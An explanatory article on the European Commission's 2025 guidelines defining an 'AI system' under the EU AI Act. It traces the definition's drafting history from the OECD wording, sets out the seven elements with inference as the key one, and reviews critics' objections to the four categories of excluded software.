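# The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an "AI system"

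## What the guidelines are and where the definition came from

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are meant to explain that definition to those who have to apply it. The Commission, the EU's executive body, published the twelve-page text in February 2025 and formally adopted it that July.

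The definition works as a gate. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a program. If the program is an AI system, the Act will normally class it as high-risk, and the lender and its supplier face the heaviest duties in the law. If it is some other kind of software, the Act's rules for AI systems ask nothing of them, even where the program turns down exactly the same applicants. (Data protection law applies either way.)

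Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a "machine-based system" with some autonomy, though the level can vary, and it "may exhibit adaptiveness" after deployment. It has objectives, which can be explicit or implicit, and to meet them it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Predictions, content, recommendations and decisions are the examples given of outputs, which must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. The Commission divides this definition into seven elements: a machine-based system, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on the environment.

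Most of the seven elements in the definition do little to distinguish AI systems from conventional software. Payroll software, for example, runs on a machine, has an objective and produces outputs that affect the world. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) follow the legal scholar Philipp Hacker in treating inference as the decisive element, since conventional software can satisfy the rest. The Commission takes much the same view and calls the capability to infer indispensable.

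### What follows from being an AI system

Meeting the definition does not by itself subject a system to much regulation. European Parliament Research, in *AI Act* (2025), presents the law as a pyramid with four levels: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and a large remainder that the Act leaves alone. The Commission writes in the guidelines that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements at all. This is slightly overstated, because Article 4, on staff's understanding of AI, covers providers and deployers of every AI system. But the duty is light, and a 2026 amendment made it lighter. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

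The definition matters most at the high-risk tier, where providers must meet standards for training data, technical documentation and quality management, among other things. These duties will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as those in Annex I.

Three texts help determine whether a program counts as an "AI system", and they differ in legal weight. Article 3(1) is binding law. Recital 12 is one of the numbered paragraphs in the preamble where EU legislators give their reasons. A recital creates no obligations of its own, but courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles. The guidelines rank below both. The Commission states in them that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.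 A company that relies on the guidelines to leave a system unregulated therefore has no protection if the Court later reads Article 3(1) more broadly. The Commission also offers no mechanical test or exhaustive list of what is or isn't an AI system, and wants each system assessed on its own characteristics.

### From a list of techniques to the word "infers"

The wording of Article 3(1) originated with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose recommendations are not binding. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as machine-based systems that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It added that they "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Trincado Castán (2024) reconstructs the drafting history in *The legal concept of artificial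 intelligence* and points out that the definition does not use the word "intelligence". He reads this as a concession that nobody could define the concept precisely. The United States wrote the same definition into a statute in 2020.

The Commission took a different route when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It kept the OECD's human-defined objectives and all three of its outputs, added "content" as a fourth, dropped autonomy, and tied the definition to technique. An AI system would be software that its makers had developed with at least one method from a list in Annex I. The list had three parts:

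- (a) machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The Commission may well have meant its list of methods to narrow the OECD's definition, but part (c) made the list very broad, because almost any program searches, optimises or computes a statistic somewhere. Critics whom Trincado Castán cites concluded that virtually every present or future computer program would fall under the law. Business groups were prominent among those who called the definition too broad. Estimates of the cost of compliance ranged from about €5,000 to €400,000, although their precision was disputed.

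Other respondents wanted to keep the definition wide or widen it further. They argued that harm comes from what software does to people, whatever method it uses, so a crude scoring rule deserves the same scrutiny as a neural network. Some proposed regulating automated decision-making as such and dropping "AI" from the name of the law. Another objection was that any closed list of techniques goes out of date, and a developer can escape the law by switching to a method that isn't on it. Critics could therefore attack the annex both for covering too much existing software and for missing future techniques.

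The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the annex in its negotiating position of late 2022. It wrote machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches into the definition itself, to separate AI from "simpler software systems", according to a press release (Council of the EU, 2022). Trincado Castán shows that the Council moved much of part (c) of the annex into two new recitals, which listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and search and optimisation methods as examples of the two remaining approaches. Logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, was classed as machine learning. The Council's draft also said that an AI system "infers" how to achieve its objectives, a verb that outlasted the rest of its definition.

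The European Parliament went back to the OECD's definition. Akin Gump's *EU negotiators agreed on a definition of AI* (March 2023) reported that Parliament's negotiators had settled on a text close to the OECD's, and Parliament adopted it that June. This version named no techniques and had no verb like "infers". Parliament described learning, reasoning and modelling as key characteristics of AI in a recital, but put none of them in the article. That left autonomy as the only element that could exclude ordinary software, and Trincado Castán considers autonomy about as hard to define as intelligence.

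Meanwhile the OECD was revising its own definition. Its member countries approved the new version in November 2023 (OECD 2024, explanatory memorandum, introduction). On 9 December 2023, according to eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, Parliament and Council announced a provisional agreement on the AI Act that followed the OECD's approach.

### How the EU's wording differs from the OECD's

The final EU definition is the first sentence of the OECD's 2023 definition, almost word for word, with one insertion about autonomy and adaptiveness.

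| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| How outputs arise | System "can" make them | System infers from its input how to generate them | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Content added | Same as OECD 2023 |
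| Effect | Influences real or virtual environments | Can influence physical or virtual environments | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | Part of the definition | Separate remark: systems vary in it | Part of the definition |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Absent | Separate remark: systems vary in it | Part of the definition, but only as something a system "may" exhibit |

In the OECD's 2023 version, autonomy and adaptiveness appear in a second sentence, as properties that vary between AI systems rather than as requirements. The EU moved both into the definition itself. For autonomy, it used the phrase from the OECD's 2019 text, which Parliament had retained, so Article 3(1) combines the older OECD wording on autonomy with the newer wording on inference. The legal effect is smaller than the table may suggest. Autonomy did become a condition, and the Commission treats it as one, but a modest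 degree of independence from human involvement is enough. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition says only that a system "may" exhibit it.

The larger difference concerns simple software, which nothing in the OECD's definition excludes. The OECD accompanies the definition with a list of what people typically mean by AI, but the list names only things that are included: techniques such as machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, fields such as computer vision and speech recognition, and specific applications of these. The definition's stated aim is only to say what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the OECD's own recommendation, and a vague boundary is less of a problem in a recommendation than in a law that carries fines. The Commission did take its building phase and use phase from the OECD memorandum's account of a system's life before and after deployment.

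*Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the Council's statement on the December deal, says the definition follows the OECD's in order to provide "sufficiently clear criteria for distinguishing AI from simpler software systems". A year earlier, the Council had used the same phrase to justify the opposite approach, a definition that named techniques. The claim is harder to accept for the 2023 definition, because "infers" is the only word in the OECD's text that could separate AI from simpler software, and the OECD's definition does not say where inference begins.

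EU legislators therefore explained in recital 12 that the definition should exclude simpler traditional software and systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". They added that the capacity to infer goes beyond "basic data processing", and named machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make inference possible. These were parts (a) and (b) of the abandoned annex, and nothing replaced part (c). The legislators also dropped the Council's reference to logistic regression, and the final Act does not mention the method.

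Parliament wanted a definition that other countries would also accept, which made the OECD's attractive, but borrowing it also meant inheriting its unclear phrases. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) document this problem more widely in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most official definitions descend from the OECD's work and inherited its ambiguities. Their main concern is the border between an AI model and the system around it, which is a separate problem from the border between AI and ordinary software, but in both cases unclear wording spreads when one definition is based on another.

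### How the Commission made the guidelines

In Article 96(1)(f) of the Act, legislators required the Commission to write guidelines on how to apply the definition in Article 3(1). Bertuzzi (2024) reported that the Commission's AI Office opened a four-week consultation on the definition and the Act's prohibited practices on 13 November 2024. The Commission then hired the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to analyse the replies.

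CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) reports that industry organisations, providers of AI systems and deployers (the organisations that use such systems) made up 47.2% of respondents, compared with 14.1% for civil society organisations, 10.7% for academics and 5.74% for citizens. Germany supplied 72 respondents, or 18.8%, which puts the total at roughly 380. CEPS warns that the exercise may not represent the people whom AI systems affect most. The mix of respondents matters when interpreting the answers, because companies that already run statistical software have a direct interest in a narrow definition.

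Nine of the 88 questions dealt with the definition. Seven of these asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how much each element needed clarifying. Inference ranked highest, with 142 respondents giving it a 10 and only 32 a 1. Adaptiveness received 111 tens and 48 ones. For autonomy, 205 respondents, more than 61%, chose a score between 8 and 10. Respondents saw much less need to clarify the other four elements, and for "machine-based system" the most common score by far was 1, from 125 respondents.

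In their written answers, many respondents feared that the definition would cover rule-based programs, tax calculators, spreadsheet macros and basic statistical models, and they asked for a list of excluded software. Linear and logistic regression came up repeatedly, usually with the argument that such models work with fixed parameters and stop learning once they are in use. This is a weak reading of Article 3(1), which makes learning after deployment optional. Some respondents seem to have seen this difficulty. AFME, a trade association for Europe's wholesale financial markets, proposed in *AI Act consultation definition of AI system and prohibited practices* that "may" exhibit adaptiveness should become "does". The Commission could not have made this change in guidelines, because it would have meant rewriting the law. AFME also asked the central question of how "basic data processing" differs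 from a model that infers.

Several respondents pushed the other way, warning that developers would relabel AI as traditional software to avoid scrutiny. CAIDP Europe, a civil society group, also wanted a clear line between AI and simple software, but it wanted the line to set apart systems that affect people's safety or rights, and a crude program could be one of those. CEPS recommended a complexity threshold, so that only models with significant complexity and learning capability would count as AI. It also recommended a list of examples and a method for assessing doubtful cases. The guidelines contain many examples but no explicit complexity threshold.

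The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, less than two months after the consultation was due to close, and the guidelines appeared four days later. The Commission released an analysis of the consultation replies after that. IDPC's *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, reported its release on 14 May.

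The guidelines exist in two official versions, which people often cite interchangeably. The title page of the February 2025 text, C(2025) 924, shows that the European Commission approved only the content of a draft on 6 February. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025 as C(2025) 5053. The wording did not change in between, and paragraphs 37 to 64, which include all the passages on excluded software, are the same in both versions, so criticism of the February text applies equally to the adopted one. In its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the Commission had promised to update the guidelines in the light of practical experience, but it did not change those paragraphs after nearly six months of public reaction.

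Legislators could have settled the matter in 2026, when they amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but they left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged. They did amend other parts of Article 3, which holds all of the Act's definitions. They rewrote point 14, on "safety component", because they judged that the old wording was too unclear for providers to work with and risked making too many systems high-risk. They also added definitions of small and mid-sized companies.

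## Autonomy, adaptiveness and inference

A system does not have to show all seven elements of the definition at the same time. The European Commission divides a system's life into a building phase, before deployment, and a use phase, after it, and accepts that an element may appear in only one of them. Its stated aim is to cover a wide range of systems. The approach is also practical, because many machine-learning systems do all their learning before release and then run unchanged. If every element had to be present in both phases, a developer could take such a system out of the Act by switching off its learning on the day of release.

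Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (2026), raises the argument that what a system does after deployment should count for more, because the Act regulates systems that companies put on the market or into service. She finds this hard to reconcile with the Commission's two phases. Her test case is SPIDeRR, a logistic regression program that estimates a person's probability of having certain rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire. During development, the program learned a weight for each symptom from patients' data. After deployment, the weights will stay fixed, and the program will put each user's answers into a formula that a person could in principle calculate by hand. She finds inference in the building phase and little or none in the use phase. Under the Commission's approach, inference in the building phase can be enough, but neither the Act nor the guidelines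 explain how to weigh the two phases against each other.

### Four elements that exclude very little

All software is machine-based. The Commission reads "machine" widely enough to include quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute.

Objectives can be explicit, such as a cost function that the developer writes into the code, or implicit, such as a goal that can only be deduced from the system's behaviour. Either kind meets this element of the definition, so it excludes almost nothing. Objectives are internal to the system, whereas the intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind for it. In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose may be to help one department with certain tasks, which also depends on factors outside the program,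 such as the instructions for use. The intended purpose matters when a company has to work out whether its AI system is high-risk, because Annex III is a list of uses.

Article 3(1) introduces its four outputs with "such as", so they are only examples. The Commission acknowledges that software has made predictions for decades and that programs without AI can also make recommendations, but it says AI systems can generally produce "more nuanced outputs" than other systems. That may be true of typical AI, but it can hardly be a condition, because Article 3(1) does not mention nuance.

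Finally, the outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Movements of a robot arm count, as do changes to data flows. The Commission explains that AI systems actively affect their surroundings. The law firm Linklaters, in its commentary *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* (2025), finds it unclear what this requires beyond producing an output. Villalobos-Quesada points out that the word "can" weakens the element further, because a potential effect of any size is enough.

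### Autonomy

The threshold for autonomy is very low. Recital 12 explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and the capability to operate without human intervention, and the Commission rules out only systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement and intervention. A system can depend on a person for every input and still meet the threshold, provided that it produces the output itself. For example, a diagnostic program meets it even if a doctor types in the symptoms, because nobody manually controls or exactly specifies the output.

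SPIDeRR would pass this test, since it calculates the probability by itself. Villalobos-Quesada is stricter and finds that SPIDeRR's autonomy in use is very limited or absent, because a user has to enter the data and start each calculation. She also asks whether a system could qualify if it infers but lacks both autonomy and adaptiveness. Under the guidelines it could not, because autonomy is necessary. It is less clear how much autonomy a system needs. The Commission asks for "some reasonable degree" of independence, but the recital does not include the word "reasonable".

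Rossi, Gennari and colleagues, in *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?* (2025), criticise the Commission for never explaining what degree of independence is reasonable. The team of legal scholars and bioengineers in Pisa tried to apply the definition to a robotic knee and ankle. To the wearer, the prosthesis is dependent because it reacts to the movement of the remaining limb, while to an engineer, the lower layers of the control software run without help once a human operator has selected the task. Each component may therefore have its own level of autonomy. This would be a serious problem if the Commission's threshold were high, but it is so low that one component that produces its own output is probably enough to meet it.

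A stronger objection is that the Commission has described automation, which ordinary software also has. Linklaters observes that most programs run automatically, and gives the example of Microsoft Word, which works without further intervention from Microsoft. Poretschkin and Naeven make the same point by comparing the Act with the classical AI literature, where an agent is autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own perceptions and learning rather than on knowledge its designer gave it. A program that follows its designer's rules without supervision has plenty of autonomy under the Act but little by this definition.

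Poretschkin and Naeven also consider a narrower reading of autonomy. In paragraph 18 of the guidelines, the Commission describes a system as independent when it can generate an output that no human has controlled by hand or "explicitly and exactly specified". If writing all the rules counts as specifying the output, purely rule-based software has no autonomy, and this element of the definition would exclude it.

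This reading is difficult to defend. The phrase is about the output, and the programmer of a tax calculator specifies the rules but not what any particular taxpayer will owe. In the same paragraph, the Commission gives an expert system, a program that applies knowledge written down by human specialists, as an example of sufficient independence. In the next paragraph, it explains that autonomy does not depend on the technique used. Even if the narrower reading were right, it would add little, because autonomy would then exclude the same rule-based programs that the inference element is supposed to exclude.

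The level of autonomy matters more once a system meets the definition, because the provider has to design human oversight to suit that level. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out in several steps using other software. It concludes that agents satisfy every element of Article 3(1), from those that ask a person to confirm every action to those that complete the whole task alone.

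### Adaptiveness

Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change its behaviour while in use. An adaptive system can give different results for the same input at different times. The word "may" in the Act's definition makes adaptiveness optional, so a model that its developer froze after training can still be an AI system.

Linklaters asks whether adaptiveness might still be an indicator of AI even though it is not a requirement. The guidelines do not answer this. Adaptiveness could be evidence that a system is AI, since a system that keeps learning from data in use is clearly deriving something from data, but its absence is not evidence that a system falls outside the definition.

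Rossi and colleagues object to equating adaptiveness with self-learning. A prosthesis may recognise that its wearer has started climbing stairs and switch to another set of control parameters. Engineers would call this adaptive, although the prosthesis has learned nothing and its internal model is unchanged. Rossi and colleagues are right about the engineering usage, but the mismatch does little harm as long as adaptiveness is an optional element of the definition.

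### What it means to infer how to generate outputs

That leaves inference to separate AI from other software. Recital 12 gives the word two meanings, obtaining outputs and deriving models or algorithms from inputs or data. Notation from statistical learning theory, which Poretschkin and Naeven use, makes the difference clear. A model is a function *h* that turns an input *x* into an output *h*(*x*). Obtaining an output means computing *h*(*x*), while deriving a model means finding *h*. In supervised learning, the training program receives many pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is the observed answer for *x*. It searches a set of permitted functions for one that predicts the observed answers closely and should also work on inputs outside the training data. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the answer.

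Any program computes outputs from inputs. Payroll software, for example, uses a function written by a person to calculate each employee's pay. If computing outputs were enough for inference, the inference requirement would exclude no software, and the distinction would have to come from how the model is derived. Poretschkin and Naeven therefore say that a system can infer when data at least partly shape the form of its input-output mapping. They add that the Act does not specify how strong this influence must be.

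The Commission bases a similar conclusion on the words "infers how to". It says that systems produce outputs mainly in the use phase, while models are derived mainly in the building phase. It argues that inferring *how to* generate an output is broader than inferring the output itself, so the phrase in Article 3(1) should be read as referring to the building phase. Recital 12 supports this reading by mentioning techniques that enable inference "while building an AI system".

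The wording of the article fits the Commission's reading less well. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), another law firm's commentary, notes that the phrase in Article 3(1) suggests an analysis of the deployment phase. The article is in the present tense and refers to "the input it receives", which most readers would take to mean the e-mail that reaches a spam filter or the application that reaches a lender. But a frozen model learns how to classify e-mails during training and does not work this out again for each new one, so the Commission's reading works only if "input" includes training data. The recital's phrase "from inputs or data" gives this some support, and the alternative would exclude most frozen models, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

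The word "inference" adds to the confusion because in machine learning it normally means applying a trained model to new data, whereas the Commission's reading places it mainly in the phase engineers call training. Rossi and colleagues would have preferred "learning" or "training" for machine learning. Those words would have been clearer, but they would not suit the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that the recital also includes.

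### Learning from data and reasoning from rules

Machine learning is one of the two families of techniques in recital 12, and covers approaches that learn from data how to achieve an objective. For example, a bank can train a fraud detector on past transactions that people have labelled as fraudulent or genuine. The Commission includes supervised, unsupervised, self-supervised and reinforcement learning in this family, as well as deep learning.

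Logic- and knowledge-based approaches work from knowledge that people have encoded. The Commission's main example is early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Developers encoded what a range of doctors knew, and the program applied that knowledge to a patient's symptoms to draw conclusions. According to the recital, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' statement *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that any one of the three is enough. On that view, an expert system qualifies because it reasons, even if it learns nothing from data.

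Recital 12 of the AI Act lists logic-based approaches among AI techniques but excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", even though people can write the rules of a logic-based system too. Data Protection Report, a blog of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, argued in 2025 that the recital contradicts itself here and that the Commission had magnified the problem. The term "logic-based" cannot settle which programs count as AI systems because, as the law firm Linklaters puts it, "All computer programs use logic."

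The Commission's emphasis on the building phase adds to the difficulty. When engineers build a machine-learning system, a program derives a model from data, but they write the rules of a traditional expert system themselves, and that system reasons later, when somebody enters a case. If inferring "how to" refers to what the system derives while being built, it is hard to see what a hand-built expert system has inferred.

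Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, had already worked through this problem before the guidelines appeared. Their starting point is a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. Its logic may be extremely complex, but it does not infer how to decide its outputs, so they classify it as ordinary software. They then imagine three systems for deciding asylum claims:

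- A system that learns its method of deciding from data is AI.
- A system that applies human-defined rules directly to each claim is not AI.
- A logic-based system that first infers a method of deciding, and then applies that method to the claim, is AI.

Hermanns and colleagues doubt that the last of these can exist, and the logicians they informally asked did not support the idea either. They argue that logic-based systems use meanings that humans have given them and produce their outputs directly, however complicated the route. They allow that expert systems with an extensive knowledge base and elaborate ways of drawing inferences might be an exception. This reading keeps "infers how to" precise, but it leaves the logic-based family almost empty, even though legislators named it in the recital.

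The Commission did the opposite and kept the category broad. It describes these systems as reasoning with deductive or inductive engines and applying rules to new situations. This description doesn't clearly separate expert systems from simple software. An expert system could be distinguished as one that combines many rules to reach a conclusion nobody wrote down, rather than carrying out a fixed procedure, but a tax calculator also combines many rules and handles new situations. The Commission also lists sorting, searching and matching among the operations through which logic-based systems can reason, and a database does all three. Later in the guidelines, it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the medical expert systems it has already classed as AI.

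Data Protection Report suggests that complexity may be the real criterion, with basic rules falling outside the definition and complex ones inside, regardless of who wrote them. That would explain many of the examples, but the recital does not say this, and the Commission set no threshold that a developer could use. Hybrid systems make the boundary even less clear. Rossi and colleagues describe prosthesis software that learns walking patterns from data while hand-written rules keep the wearer safe. Because its rules were not defined "solely" by people, such software is easier to place inside the definition than a pure expert system.

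The European Law Institute, an association that works on European legal reform, proposed an alternative test in its response to the consultation. *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) describes the test's three factors: how much data or specialist knowledge went into development, how far the system creates know-how in operation, and how formally indeterminate its outputs are. The test treats data and encoded knowledge alike, so it can cover expert systems without fitting them into a concept of learning. But all three factors are matters of degree, so someone would still have to choose a threshold. The Institute's presenters warned that the guidelines could lead people to misclassify spelling and grammar checkers as AI. That concern is reasonable, because one of the Commission's examples of logic-based AI is language software that identifies the grammatical parts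 of a sentence.

### Two spam filters

The definition works better for distinguishing learned rules from hand-written ones. The Commission's example of supervised learning is a spam filter that developers train on e-mails people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and which then classifies new messages using the patterns it found. Such a filter still uses learned rules if it stops learning once it is in use, whereas a filter that blocks any message containing a word from a list an office manager typed in uses hand-written ones.

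| Element | Filter trained on labelled e-mails | Filter with a hand-written word list |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes: it classifies each message itself | Yes: it classifies each message itself |
| Adaptiveness | None, and none required | None, and none required |
| Objectives | Explicit: make few errors on the labelled e-mails | Explicit: block messages that contain a listed word |
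| Inference | Yes: training derives the rule from the e-mails | No: a person wrote the whole rule |
| Outputs | A decision to block or deliver | A decision to block or deliver |
| Influence on an environment | Yes: it changes what reaches the inbox | Yes: it changes what reaches the inbox |

Only inference separates the trained spam filter from the word list. On the narrower reading of autonomy, the word list would fail that element too, for the same reason, that a person wrote its rule. Accuracy doesn't affect the comparison, and a carefully chosen word list might catch more spam than a badly trained model.

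The difference may not be visible in the finished product either. Suppose a training program selects the fifty words that best separate spam from other mail in the labelled examples, and the office manager happens to choose the same fifty. Both filters will block the same messages, but only the first uses a rule derived from data. An inspector could not tell them apart by sending test e-mails and would have to find out how each list was made.

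## The four kinds of software the guidelines exclude

Recital 12 excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", such as a hand-written list of spam words. In paragraphs 40 to 51 of the guidelines, the European Commission also excludes some software that learns from data. It sorts the excluded software into four categories: systems for improving mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, systems based on classical heuristics, and simple prediction systems.

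In paragraph 41, the Commission gives one reason for excluding all four. Some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside the definition because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". This reason doesn't fit every category, because the Commission says basic data processing involves no inference.

It also fits badly with the rule that adaptiveness is optional, under which a frozen spam filter can still be an AI system. The Commission had told respondents to its 2024 consultation that the degree of adaptiveness was "not decisive" for telling AI from other software (the text appears in ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence*, 2024). Self-adjustment is not enough to make a system AI either, because paragraph 45 allows optimisation systems that adjust themselves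 automatically to be excluded. *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out the odd result that a static neural network is AI, while an optimiser that keeps refining its parameters in use is not.

### Basic data processing

The least controversial exclusion covers programs that follow fixed instructions from people, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The Commission's examples include a database query that finds every customer who bought a given product last month, a standard spreadsheet without AI features, and software that calculates a population average from a survey. The exclusion also covers programs that only describe data, test hypotheses or draw charts, such as a sales dashboard with totals, regional averages and trends, or polling software that checks whether a result is statistically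 significant.

These examples address much of what worried companies during the consultation. In a note on its financial regulation site, Linklaters accepts that the guidelines give some assurance that the definition is not meant to cover many traditional systems.

The Commission's dashboard example is stronger than its explanation, which is that the dashboard does not recommend how to improve sales or which products to promote. If a programmer added a rule that recommended promoting last month's best-selling product, recital 12 would still exclude the dashboard, because a person wrote the whole rule.

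### Classical heuristics

A heuristic is a shortcut for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses the minimax algorithm. The program looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and rates each move as if the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. If the opponent's replies to one move lead to scores of +3 and −2, and the replies to another lead to +1 and 0, the program rates the moves −2 and 0 and plays the second. A programmer wrote the formula for the scores, which might give nine points for a queen and five for a rook.

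The Commission excludes this chess program because it applies predefined rules and can assess positions without learning from data. But learning from data is not the only way to meet the definition, since recital 12 also covers logic- and knowledge-based approaches. In paragraph 39, the Commission lists search methods and expert systems among these approaches, and describes them as applying predefined rules, among other things, to new situations. Minimax is a search method that applies predefined rules to positions that may never have come up before. The program therefore fits both the description of AI in paragraph 39 and the exclusion in paragraph 48.

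Data Protection Report also finds it unclear why a rule-based approach should count against the chess program when paragraph 39 includes several rule-based approaches. Its own theory, that the Commission is separating basic rules from complex ones, does not solve the problem, since it calls this program "highly complex". The other features the Commission mentions are no more useful. The Commission writes that classical heuristics typically involve pattern recognition or trial and error. But it also treats a limited capacity to analyse patterns as a reason for exclusion, and it describes reinforcement learning, which it classes as AI, as learning by trial and error.

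Medical expert systems raise the same difficulty. The Commission counts early diagnosis programs as AI in paragraph 39 but mentions "non-AI" expert systems in paragraph 55. It says only that the non-AI systems typically rely on historical data, scientific data or predefined rules and cannot cope with an environment as complex as the one a self-driving car faces. The early diagnosis programs also relied on predefined rules and could not have coped with such an environment. Perhaps paragraph 55 refers to simpler medical software, such as a program that looks up a dose in a table, and paragraph 39 to programs that chain many rules together. That distinction would be sensible, but the Commission does not make it, so the manufacturer of a rule-based diagnostic program can find support for either classification.

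### Systems for improving mathematical optimisation

Mathematical optimisation means finding the values that make some quantity as small or as large as possible, for example to find the shortest delivery route. In paragraph 42, the Commission excludes systems that improve optimisation or that "accelerate and approximate" well-established methods. It names linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods, and lawyers disagree about whether this exempts regression models used to assess people.

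The Commission's two worked examples both contain machine learning:

- **Weather simulation.** A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how each one changes. Turbulence and the physics of cloud droplets happen on a much smaller scale, and detailed calculations of them are slow. A trained model can approximate the result quickly and pass it to the established physics model.
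- **Satellite communication.** Machine learning models predict network traffic and help to divide power and bandwidth among a satellite's transponders, the units that relay signals. Traditional methods may be too slow when demand shifts between regions in real time. The Commission specifies that the performance is similar to that of established methods.

In paragraph 45, the Commission says that any self-adjustment in such systems serves to improve computational performance, rather than to adjust their decision-making models "in an intelligent way". This explanation fits the weather model fairly well, since that model replaces one calculation with a faster one. It fits the satellite system less well, because dividing bandwidth among regions is itself a decision. It is also unclear whether the satellite system would become AI if it outperformed the established methods.

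Linklaters objects that the Commission seems to have judged the weather model by its purpose rather than its technology. The objection appears to be right, because the model learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs, just as a spam filter does, and Article 3(1) contains no exception for models that speed up other calculations. The low risk of using such models may be a good reason to leave them unregulated, but the Act deals with risk separately, in its rules on which AI systems are high-risk.

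Linklaters also calls the exclusion of optimisation "odd", since many AI tools mainly perform optimisation. Poretschkin and Naeven point out that training a model is itself an optimisation problem, because it means searching for the parameters that minimise a loss function. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques in paragraph 39. The exclusion therefore makes sense only if it covers software that improves an optimisation method, not software that merely uses one. Data Protection Report doubts that the exclusion would cover a system that combines optimisation with other techniques.

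### The contradiction with recital 12

The reason given in paragraph 42 has attracted the most criticism. The Commission writes that the excluded models "have the capacity to infer" but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". According to recital 12, an AI system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The guidelines therefore describe systems that can infer without going beyond basic data processing, although in the recital inference is what takes a system beyond it.

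The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) pointed out this contradiction on 7 February 2025, the day after the guidelines appeared. Poretschkin and Naeven also find the passage confusing and conclude that the guidelines allow two readings of where inference begins.

One possible way to reconcile the texts is to note that the recital refers to the capacity "of an AI system" to infer, so other systems could have a weaker capacity that does not go beyond basic data processing. Paragraph 41, which describes systems that infer "in a narrow manner", suggests that the Commission had something like this in mind. But the Commission also calls inference the condition that distinguishes AI systems from other systems. If both kinds can infer, inference alone does not distinguish them, and a developer needs a further test to tell strong inference from weak, which Article 3(1) does not contain.

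Even with this repair, the guidelines remain inconsistent. In paragraph 46, the Commission defines basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage of a system's life, and gives machine learning as an example of a technique such systems do not use. The weather and satellite models use machine learning, so they cannot be basic data processing under that definition. A court would have good reason to prefer the recital, which outranks the guidelines.

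### Long use as a sign that software is not AI

The Commission adds that a system's use "in consolidated manner for many years" may indicate that it doesn't go beyond basic data processing. ICCL replies that the length of use "should be irrelevant". Linklaters calls it "hardly a principled basis" for defining AI and suspects that it reflects the old idea that AI is whatever computers still can't do.

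Data Protection Report suggests a better rationale, which is that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand, so familiar methods need less attention. That policy is plausible, but a method's age is a poor test of whether a system infers. The Commission includes early medical expert systems, which are among the oldest AI programs. If age counted for much, today's image classifiers would also gradually leave the Act's scope without any change in how they work.

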